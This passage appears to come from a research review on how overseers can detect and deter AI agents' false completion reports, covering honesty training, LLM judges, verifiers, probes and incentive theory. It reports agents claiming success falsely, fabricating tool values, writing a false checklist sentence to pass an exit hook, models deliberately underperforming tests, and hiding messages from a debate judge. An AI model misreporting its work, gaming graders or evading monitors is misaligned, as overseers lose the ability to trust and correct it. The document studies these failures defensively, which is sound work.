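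Self-Report Fine-Tuning, another method in this group, trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. *Split Personality Training* reports that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to draw them out. That is much wider transfer than the GPT-5.6 results would suggest, though the models were answering direct questions rather than writing unprompted completion reports.

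### When one of the answers can't be checked

In much real work, a grader can verify one possible answer but not the other. For example, if a model says a program has a bug and gives an input that triggers it, the grader can run the program on that input to check. But if the model says the program is correct, passing tests can't prove it right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what training does in that situation.

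Suppose the developer gives a reward of *b* for answering "correct", without checking, and *r* for answering "buggy" with an input that triggers a bug. If the program is buggy, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and get *b* for certain, or look for an input that triggers the bug, which it finds with probability *p*. The training method samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Attempts to find the bug earn *pr* on average, so training reinforces them over bluffs when *pr* exceeds *b*. One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a verified bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

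Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two small coding models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing almost all the time in most runs with *pr*/*b* well below 1, but in no run with *pr*/*b* above 1.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. Training makes the model's attempts succeed more often, which raises *p*, but meanwhile bluffs replace attempts. At a ratio of 0.95 on the logic puzzles, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When the researchers rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in all four runs. Random rewards did not train the model to get better at proving what it said.

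Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both coding models began to call correct programs buggy. By the end of training, one recognised 45% of correct programs, down from 80%, and the other 52%, down from 74%. At a ratio of 2, neither got worse at this. The best reward for these models was therefore within a fairly narrow range, and a developer would have to find it again for each model and task.

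The mathematics test had the same structure with the roles reversed. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a penalty limit of about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, but at about 8.9 it said "I don't know" almost every time. Heavy penalties for false success claims similarly risk making agents report failure even when they have succeeded.

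Bottman and Oblomkov recommend giving a large reward for verified answers at first and cutting it once the model has improved. They tried this on the harder logic puzzles, starting with a phase that rewarded only answers the checker could verify. After the cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest throughout. In three runs trained at the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

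On the easier puzzles, the collapsed models still encoded the right answer internally. Before the reward training began, the researchers had trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. After the training, the models gave the same answer to nearly all of these puzzles, but the classifier, given one puzzle of each kind, could still tell which was which 92% to 99% of the time.

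### Twenty trainings of the same model

Developers often teach a model to admit failure and then train it further on tasks that reward only success. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines how this later training affects the model's admissions.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of admitting that a search had failed. They then trained it 20 separate times with a reward for correct answers only, varying only random choices such as the order of the problems.

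The 20 models ended up about equally good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the test problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. When a model didn't admit failure, it either submitted the wrong answer without comment or claimed that it was right. One response included a "verification" that reached the target of 10, then submitted an expression that equals 15.

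That range matters a lot to an overseer. Suppose two models each solve 42% of their problems and never report a failure when they have succeeded. If one admits 90% of its failures, it has succeeded 88% of the time when it reports no failure. If the other admits only 26%, that figure falls to 49%. An overseer who looked only at the solve rate would not see this difference.

The training did not make the models less honest on the whole. They admitted 63% of failures on average, compared with 68% before, and the rate rose in half of the 20 models and fell in the other half. Since the reward did not depend on admissions, small accidents in training could push the rate either way. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding, moved the rate between 19% and 85% even with every random choice held fixed. In another test, the researchers made ten copies of one half-trained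 model and continued training each on different random samples. The copies ended anywhere from 11% to 88%, though this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

The results were similar for a polite phrase. When some training examples began with "Thanks for the question" for no particular reason, later models used the phrase between 0% and 90% of the time. But 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end when the examples tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt. So an agent should be more likely to keep a reporting habit if its training specifies exactly when to use it. For example, "If you have not opened every file, list the ones you skipped" is a better rule than a general instruction to be honest.

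Feng and colleagues also divided an admission into five stages: the model checks its answer, recognizes the failure, reaches a point where it could report it, starts the report, and finishes it. In Countdown, the models nearly always reached the point where a report could begin, but differed in what they did next. Inserting the paragraph break that had come before admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent, so telling an agent that it has failed may be less useful than giving it an obvious place to report the failure. Other tasks had a different weak stage. On number grids, models seldom checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking.

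The obvious remedy is to reward admissions of failure directly. In the researchers' coding experiments, this made admissions more frequent as long as the model still admitted failure occasionally. Once admissions had disappeared from its sampled answers, there were none to reinforce. A developer therefore has to start rewarding admissions before they disappear, or use examples to teach the model to admit failure again.

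Feng and colleagues tried a different remedy, which they call reference anchoring. Whenever the model gave a wrong but properly formatted answer, training penalised it for drifting from its starting version. Across 20 runs, this cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. It also slowed learning, which explains part of the reduction in spread, and lowered the solve rate by about six percentage points. On a seven-billion-parameter version of the model, the spread fell by about two-thirds, false success claims fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the solve rate rose slightly.

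Anchoring preserves whatever honesty the starting model had, so it doesn't help if that model was already dishonest. The instability isn't universal, since smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models found no comparable spread. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model is prone to it, and can't find out from a single training run.

### When the agent's preferences are unknown

The experiments so far tested particular models under particular rewards. Bergemann and colleagues study what rewards can achieve in principle when the designer doesn't know an agent's preferences or abilities.

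They treat abilities as a kind of hard evidence. One agent ranks at least as high as another in their "verification order" if it can pass every evaluation the other can. For example, an agent that can review 100 files can pass for one that can review only 60, but not the reverse.

Their first result, a revelation principle, narrows the search to simple schemes, which can achieve anything that one round of communication followed by rewards can. The designer asks the agent what type it is, recommends what to do, and sets the rewards so that the agent does best by answering honestly and following the recommendation. The rewards have to deter lying and disobeying in combination, because an agent might first pretend to be weak and then use its full strength for something else.

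The second result gives a test for which behaviour rewards can support. Suppose each agent in a loop could imitate the next, with the last imitating the first. If the agents would gain in total by doing so, no set of bonuses can keep them all honest, because a bonus that keeps one agent honest gives the agent behind it more reason to imitate that agent. If agents can imitate only weaker agents, no such loop exists, and the designer can always reward strong agents enough to reveal their strength.

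In the file review, this approach can produce a truthful report without evidence. Before any deduction, the agent from the cheap-talk example gets its highest payoff when the overseer's estimate exceeds the truth by 0.1. If the developer knows about the 0.1, it can deduct 0.2 times the share of files the agent claims to have read, which makes the exact truth the agent's best report. For an agent that read a share *s* and claims *a*, the payoff is then −(*a* − *s* − 0.1)² − 0.2*a*, which is highest at *a* = *s*.

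Now suppose half of the agents exaggerate by 0.1, the other half want to report the exact truth, and the developer can't tell which is which. An exaggerator that passes for truthful avoids the deduction, and by overstating its work it gains 0.01 over an honest report on the truthful agents' terms. A truthful agent that accepted the exaggerator's terms would gain 0.01 by understating its work. Because each type gains by taking the other's terms, no bonus deters both, so the developer can't get exact reports from every agent by rewarding what they say.

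The original agent in the file review is even harder to train to admit failure, because it aims for the highest possible estimate whatever it did. A reward based only on its report can at best make it indifferent between the truth and a lie, so the developer also needs evidence of the work.

Bergemann and colleagues also consider a designer that can only grant or withhold permissions, as companies do when they test a model and then decide what it may do. If more capable models are less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew everything. It wants to give capable models more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability, and the biased ones can't pass the test. If more capable models are more biased, the designer would want to restrict models that do well, so capable models would do badly on purpose. Testing is then useless, and the best policy is to give every model the same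 permissions.

An overseer might similarly excuse an agent from supplying proof if it passes a demanding test. This is safe if the agents that can pass are also more honest. The evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and misreported its work less often, but GPT-5 was more capable than o3 and gave more false values in Apollo's test with a strong goal.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to agents that work for the same overseer over time. Future permissions can then reward today's honest report, so an overseer could relax its demands in stages as an agent builds up a record. For current models, this presumably requires training that carries the consequences of one job over to the next.

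### What the grader has to see

Training can replace proof only where the grader can distinguish work the agent did from work it only claims to have done. In the experiments above, the grader knew that the task was impossible, ran the program, or did the arithmetic. A grader that reads only the closing message rewards the more convincing message, which trains the agent to claim success.

Yang and colleagues cite two examples of this. In a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, a model meant to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. An assistant trained by a method called SALMON began to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own work. Some graders are harder to fool. In another study they cite, a fixed persuasive answer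 with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, though more elaborate attacks did better.

When training an agent to review files, a developer could grade its reports against execution records. A program would list the files the agent opened and compare that list with the report. The score would have to reward the agent for correctly stating which files it had not opened, as well as penalise false statements, or it would encourage the agent to leave those files unmentioned.

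Overseers could then ask for less proof in deployment. They would still need to measure honesty in each new version of a model, since training twice with the same method can produce models that admit failure at very different rates. If an overseer picks 150 success claims at random from real work, checks them thoroughly and finds none false, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such claims are false. If its checks catch only half of false claims, it needs to check about 300 to be equally confident. For routine jobs, checking a sample is far less work than demanding proof with every report. Where a single false report could do serious damage, 2% is too many, and the overseer should still require proof each time.

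## Can the overseer judge the proof it receives?

The first two views assume that the overseer reads evidence correctly. This is reasonable when the proof is a set of receipts, because a program can count them. But an agent may also submit a long transcript, a folder of test results or a written argument that the work meets the request. An overseer with thousands of runs can't read all of this, so it usually has another language model, called an LLM judge, evaluate it. If confident wording persuades the judge, the agent can again gain by claiming success without achieving it.

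Advani found these judges close to useless at catching false success, while others have built judges that agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Their performance seems to depend more on what the judge examines than on which model it uses.

### Judges that read the transcript

Advani had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini review 295 recorded runs from tau2-bench, split about evenly between false successes, real successes and honest failures. Each model had to judge whether the agent had completed the task and report its confidence. Advani tried five versions of the prompt, including one with a checklist, one without the agent's closing message and one without anything the agent had written.

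He scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Of the 25 combinations of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message scored highest, at 0.640, and five scored below 0.5.

Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Sonnet scored 0.632 with it. Advani compares this with 0.640 and concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it. But he added the specification to the plain prompt, on which Sonnet scored 0.576, so it helped a little. A judge that knows the expected actions should still do much better than 0.632.

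The judges seem to have treated confident language as proof. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure. Some of this gap is justified, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But the gap also means that a failing agent looks better to the judge if it hides the failure. Wording can't fully explain the judges' errors, because removing the closing message raised the scores of four judges but left all of them below 0.65.

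Advani repeated the experiment on AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agent's sequence of calls to the apps. The best score was 0.537, which he presents as a second failure for the judges. But this test compared false successes with honest failures, so the agent had failed in every run. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" each time and also scored about 0.5. Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative because they show it rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. Advani says the judges took longer, more complex sequences of calls as a sign that the agent had finished.

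### Simple detectors

Advani also trained much simpler detectors that learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. One scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

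The detector's advantage is real, although the comparison between 72% and 13% is not quite fair. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of runs can find at most 22% of them. At its published error rates, the judge would find about 16% of the false successes in the detector's mix of runs, and only one in nine of its flags would be correct.

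A trained detector's main weakness is that it learns the vocabulary of one domain. When Advani trained detectors on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the detectors scored no more than 0.70 on average. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest detector reached 0.79 to 0.83. An overseer would therefore need a set of runs with known outcomes for each new kind of work.

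An agent could also learn to avoid the telltale words. As a first test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. Two judges changed their verdicts on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained explicit admissions of failure. Each rewritten message claimed a success that had not happened, so "false success" was now the correct label for all 50 runs. On that reading, the detector caught 10 and missed 40, but Advani counts the 10 as the detector's errors.

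### Stronger models as judges

Advani's judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models as reviewers of coding work, and most did little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 92.2% of the correct work but also 77.0% of the wrong work. If half of all submissions are correct, one that Opus accepts has only a 55% chance of being correct. GPT-6 Astra was stricter but even worse at telling correct work from wrong, accepting 41.6% of the correct work and 40.4% of the wrong work. These rates may differ for other kinds of coding work.

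Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, upgraded an older judge of web tasks from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without changing its method. On one set of runs, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. The upgrade mostly made the judge stricter, and its overall agreement with people improved only modestly.

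Judges do better when the question is narrower. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of procedural violations by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, people checked 150 of a judge's answers about specific violations and found 89.3% correct. Smyth and colleagues also gave their OverclaimBench judge a narrow job. It compared reports with lists of untouched files and never saw the transcripts. An overseer should probably ask "Does this report claim to cover any file on this list?" rather than "Did the agent finish?"

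### Judges that look for evidence themselves

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before seeing what the agent did, so it can't adapt them to the agent's account. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than anything the agent wrote. On two sets of human-labelled runs, it accepted 1% and 8% of the failures, but rejected almost a third of the successes.

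The verifier agreed with human labels about as well as the human reviewers agreed with each other. When reviewers saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the reviewers had missed these failures at first, so replacing the verifier with a person would not remove the problem.

A judge can also inspect the computer after the agent has finished, as *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes. VeriCUA searches files, databases and screens for evidence on each requirement. It separates attested evidence, such as the contents of a saved file, from asserted evidence, such as the agent's statement that it saved the file. It can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement was met. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports but left 18%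 to 30% of runs undecided, depending on the test environment.

VeriCUA also benefited more from a stronger model than two judges with fixed procedures did. On a set of difficult recorded runs, switching to a larger Gemini model raised VeriCUA's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while the other two judges' accuracy changed by −0.7 and +0.4 points.

The last two columns apply the audit formulas from the third view to these error rates. Suppose again that an accepted success claim earns 1, an admission earns 0 and a rejected claim brings a penalty of 4. The fourth column gives the share of success claims the overseer must check to remove the gain from lying. The last column gives the average loss to an honest agent whose good work the judge rejects, as a share of the reward for success.

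| Judge and test | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Claims to check | Honest agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, *BOBA* | 92.9% | 1.2% | Even 100% is too few | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, *BOBA* | 77.0% | 7.8% | 87% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra, *BOBA* | 40.4% | 58.4% | 34% | 98% |
| Universal Verifier, first set | 1% | 32% | 20% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 8% | 31% | 22% | 34% |
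| VeriCUA, Android tasks | 7.7% | 12.1% | 22% | 13% |
| VeriCUA, scientific software | 5.4% | 40.0% | 21% | 42% |

The table shows that a judge can catch nearly all bad work and still reject a lot of good work from honest agents. The tests used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. It counts VeriCUA's undecided runs as rejections, so an overseer could reject less good work by sending those runs to a person. False claims may be harder to catch than failures in general, which would raise the share of claims the overseer needs to check.

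### Claims, checks and counterexamples

A judge that inspects the work can still give a verdict that the overseer has to take on trust. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that keeps the evidence for each verdict so that someone else can run the checks again. It divides the work among six separate model roles:

1. An extractor breaks the agent's account into small claims and records which claims depend on others. It does this before any checks take place.
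2. A compiler lists what must be true for each claim to hold. For the final claim, that the task is complete, it works from the task and basic facts about the starting files, without seeing the agent's account. The agent therefore can't replace the original goal with an easier one, such as "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic tries to think of a case in which every requirement holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a requirement fails. The compiler then repairs the list.
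4. An oracle proposes a way to check each requirement, such as running a test or inspecting a file.
5. An executor carries out the check and saves the result.
6. A reviewer decides whether the check was adequate and whether the executor ran it properly.

An ordinary program combines the results by fixed rules. No model can declare the job verified, and a check that crashes never counts as a pass. A log of the agent's actions can't satisfy a requirement about the finished work. The system needs conclusive evidence to refute a claim.

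Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents do by typing commands. For each of the 89 tasks, the system had to pick a successful run out of five. It got 80 tasks right, compared with 74 for a judge that used the same model to score transcripts. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs, and on those the system got 30 right and the judge got 24. The judge had trouble telling the runs for these 36 tasks apart, giving 139 of the 180 a score between 0.45 and 0.55.

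This is good evidence that saved checks help choose between runs, but an overseer usually has one report to accept or reject. The scoring rule also gave credit if any of the runs tied for first place had succeeded, which may favour a system with only a few possible verdicts.

In two of the six mistakes, the system verified failed work because it had treated something the agent produced as the truth. In a database recovery task, for example, it checked the agent's answer against the agent's own repaired copy. In two others, it read the task too literally. It rejected a good video-processing program for importing a standard Python module when the task had named three other libraries. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. In a follow-up, a stronger model corrected some errors of this kind but repeated the database and video mistakes.

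In one case, the system found an error that the benchmark's official tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, a vector that the matrix stretches without changing its direction. The official tests checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found a two-by-two example for which rounding made the program return a wrong vector. The agent's later stress test had also shown a failure on a two-by-two matrix, but the agent kept the faulty method.

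An overseer can check this refutation by running the program on the same matrix, without having to trust the verifier. But no single example can prove that the program is always right, so judges that must supply replayable evidence are easier to trust when they reject work than when they accept it.

The system can also help an agent before it reports. When an agent could submit claims as it worked and see any counterexamples the system found, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 11 of 12 sample problems from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath instead of 8. But the runs took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may have come from the extra work. In the main test, checking one finished run took tens of minutes, while an agent could produce one in about three minutes for $0.02. Because checking is so slow, an overseer would probably use the system for a random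 sample of reports or for jobs where a mistake would be serious.

### Reading the agent's internal activity

An overseer that runs the model itself can use evidence that the agent doesn't choose to show. *MCAIR* trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to estimate the chance that the final report will falsely imply that the agent completed the task as asked. The probe combines the activity at the first step, a weighted average of the activity over the steps just before the end, and the activity as the model begins the report.

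The researchers collected 3,210 runs by three small open models, and 940 of those runs ended in a false report. The probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while the best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The judges did about as well with only the last 30% of the transcript as they did with all of it, and often slightly better.

When the estimated risk rose above one half, the system told the agent to review its evidence and correct its report. Across two models and three prompts, this cut the share of false reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 80.9% to 19.7% with a prompt not to give up, and from 33.1% to 9.8% with a prompt to be honest.

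The detection scores may be too optimistic. All the false reports came from tasks the researchers had made impossible, while most of the honest reports came from normal tasks, so the probe could have learned partly to recognise impossible tasks. The probe used the model's activity at the first step, before any tool could fail, and when the researchers removed that activity, the score for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.92 to 0.87. They also did not train an agent to evade the probe. Most customers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't see a model's internal activity, so only the supplier could use this method.

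### True statements that steer the judge

An agent can still influence a judge that detects every false statement by choosing which true ones to present. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an agent that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the agent also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance. It can prove its case using only accurate evidence, chosen to suggest poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict about safety but may form an unjustified belief about the cause.

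They analyse this mathematically for a debate about a long computation. One AI model reports the probability of each step's outcome. A second model can challenge any report, and the judge then checks the disputed step. If the first model shifts every report by a small amount Δ in a direction that depends on a hidden message, the judge won't uphold a challenge to any single step, and the model's chance of winning hardly changes. But over *T* steps, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the judge could work out the whole message. With the constants in their protocol, Δ has to be below 1/2,400, so it would take millions of steps to reveal much.

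Holland and colleagues suggest also letting the second model challenge a consistent drift across many steps. In their analysis, a model that reports honestly still wins a true case at least 60% of the time under this rule, while one with a persistent shift large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the rule catches only this method of steering.

In the file review, an agent could truthfully report that it skipped 40 files and still describe the defects it found in an order that makes one part of the code seem safer than it is. This isn't a false completion report, because the claim about coverage is correct. An overseer that uses the report for other decisions should therefore specify in advance which findings the agent must list and in what order, as the second view recommends for test results.

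### The missing test

Most of these experiments used evidence from agents that had no reason to persuade the judge. The closest exception is *Gaming the Judge* (2026), in which an agent wrote its reasoning in a persuasive style chosen by the researchers, and two judges overestimated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. But the agent had not learned from experience what would convince those judges.

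A better test would train agents on tasks with known outcomes and reward them whenever a judge accepted their work. Some agents would choose which evidence to show, while others would have to supply the evidence on a list fixed in advance. Researchers could measure how often each judge accepted failed work and rejected good work as training went on. The test would need to include current models, judges that inspect the finished work, and new judges that the agents had not trained against. If false acceptances rose only when agents chose the evidence, overseers could keep the judges and specify the required evidence in advance. If they rose in both groups, a judge's approval would not be enough to justify a reward.

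## Do agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

The economic models assume that an agent knows what it did, foresees what the overseer will conclude from each report, and picks the report that brings the most reward. A salesman or a borrower comes close to this, but a language model may not. It might make a false report by mistake, without knowing that it is false, or out of habit, without comparing rewards. In either case, an overseer could announce that reports without receipts will earn no reward and still get the same reports as before.

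### Rival explanations

Ryan Greenblatt thinks current agents pursue the appearance of success. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from April 2026, he describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that were hard to check. He suspects that graders in training rewarded work that looked complete, and that the models picked up habits that scored well, such as skipping the parts most likely to go visibly wrong. He doubts that these habits come from a single coherent goal or any intent to sabotage.

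An agent can also learn the wrong goal from training that never rewarded a false report. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right. An agent trained on small folders could similarly learn to produce reports that cover every file, rather than to report honestly. As long as it read every file, both goals would lead to the same reports and earn the same reward. Only when it met a folder too tedious to finish would the learned goal lead it to report on files it hadn't read.

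The simplest explanation for a false success report is that the agent misread a tool's output or lost track during a long run, and reported success by mistake.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an overseer changes its rules on evidence.

| Explanation | The overseer announces a rule | The developer enforces a rule only in training | The overseer changes a rule without notice |
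|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic choice | Reports change at once if the agent believes the announcement | Reports stay honest only where the agent thinks the rule applies | No change until the agent finds out |
| Habits of looking successful | Some change, with evasions | New habits carry over to similar tasks | No change |
| A goal that matched honest work in training | Change only if the rule affects that goal | No change unless training includes tasks where the two diverge | No change |
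| Plain error | No change unless the rule makes the agent check | Fewer errors if the agent learns to check | No change |

An overseer who changes the rule without telling the agent learns little at first, because every explanation of the agent's behavior predicts the same reports. The overseer learns more by changing what the agent believes about the rule while keeping the real payoffs the same. Different explanations may also hold for the same model on different tasks.

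### When a tool fails quietly

The best evidence for plain error comes from Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The tool always failed, sometimes by returning an error but more often by reporting success and returning something useless. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a policy against disclosing balances.

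Between 10% and 25% of responses were dishonest, depending on the system prompt. The table shows the rates under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "Success", with the value garbled | 23.3% |
| "Success", with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
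| "Success", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |

The model was honest when the tool returned a timeout error, but it invented a balance when the real one was redacted and it had to infer the failure itself. An agent that only wanted to look successful would have had equal reason to invent a balance in both cases, because nothing in the set-up rewarded one lie more than the other.

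Adding one instruction cut the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. The instruction required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and listed the kinds of output that count as failure. Of 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. The instruction offered no reward or penalty, so a theory based only on payoffs wouldn't predict such a large effect.

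Instructions that only told the model to verify the output were less effective, leaving 4.5% to 6.5% of responses dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the instruction worked because it named an alternative to answering, though the list of failures may also have helped. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding the instruction to the prompts of three frameworks cut dishonesty by a factor of about two to five, compared with sixteen under the researchers' own prompt.

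Because the tool failed in every trial, a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. An overseer should therefore test the instruction on working tools too. The overseer could also have the surrounding software convert empty or redacted results into explicit errors, as Sethi and colleagues suggest, so that the agent has less to infer.

But error can't explain all false reports. The agents tested by Guo and colleagues had no download tool, so they could hardly have believed that a download had succeeded. Those tested by Smyth and colleagues had tool records showing which files they had skipped.

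### What agents admit when asked

Greenblatt's experience suggests that agents often have the relevant facts and leave them out of their reports. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done, but described the failure correctly when he later asked.

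An agent that wanted the highest possible estimate would have kept up the claim, so a habit specific to closing reports explains this better. A strategic agent might also confess, though, if it took the question as a sign that a check was coming. Either way, an overseer can ask a separate question after the report with little effort. The question might stop working if developers began to reward agents for reassuring answers.

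Redwood Research's post also reports that Greenblatt told the agent to work thoroughly and resist stopping early, but it often stopped early anyway. A checklist helped somewhat, and a second agent that reviewed the work helped more, but the first agent sometimes excused gaps by citing time constraints that didn't exist. He then added software that blocked the agent from exiting until it wrote a sentence saying it had completed the checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't completed the checklist.

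These evasions look like habits, but they could also be strategic. The agent could write the exit sentence whether or not it had finished the checklist, so a strategic agent would have written it too. A better test would have required a receipt from each step of the checklist. If the agent had still stopped early, without all the receipts, it would have been ignoring its incentives.

Greenblatt's post is one person's account of two models, on tasks harder and less typical than most users', and he calls some of his interpretations guesses. He estimated that his countermeasures solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. So announcing rules changed the models' behaviour, but he had to keep closing loopholes.

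### Beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested directly whether models act on what they think a grader rewards. They changed a model's beliefs about its grader by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the copies behaved.

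The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents also had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what another party wanted. If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may adopt that style because it assumes its developers like it too. When the grader and the developers disagree, the model's choice shows whom it follows. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most tests.

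They then used it on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
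| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it had already been acting much as if its grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader valued honesty was enough to change that. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying a regulatory report.

The grader's preferences also gained influence on harmless choices of coding style during training. The influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, relative to one another, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

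On this evidence, agents' responses to incentives can move closer to what the theory assumes as training continues. But the models tested were unreleased versions from a single training run, and the tests concerned promises and falsified data, not completion reports. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. An overseer normally announces its rules in a prompt, so its announcements could have a smaller effect than the tests found.

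The result should also worry an overseer that rarely checks, because an agent that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest where it expects no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Good results in training therefore can't show which kind the developer has.

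### Language models in disclosure and audit games

Few experiments have put language models into the games that economists study. The closest to the theory of disclosure is *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model, the sender, has 12 or 24 facts about something such as a used car and describes it to another model, the receiver. Half of the facts can be checked, but the receiver can check only a few of them. The sender's goal is usually to get a favorable assessment of the car from the receiver. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff slightly, and a claim that a check proves false reduces it by a lot.

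The researchers paired a Grok sender with a GPT-5-mini receiver and varied the rules. When the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, the sender nearly stopped inventing things but left out more of the unfavourable facts. Both results are what the theory predicts for a self-interested sender. The comparison covered only this pair of models, and both knew the rules and payoffs.

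Other models responded differently to the same payoffs. GPT-4.1 mini almost never misstated a fact but left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Kimi K2 Thinking invented facts despite the penalty. Inventing facts worked well in the smaller games, but in the larger ones receivers caught Kimi more often and Grok overtook it. An overseer that knows only the payoffs would therefore predict some models' behavior much better than others'.

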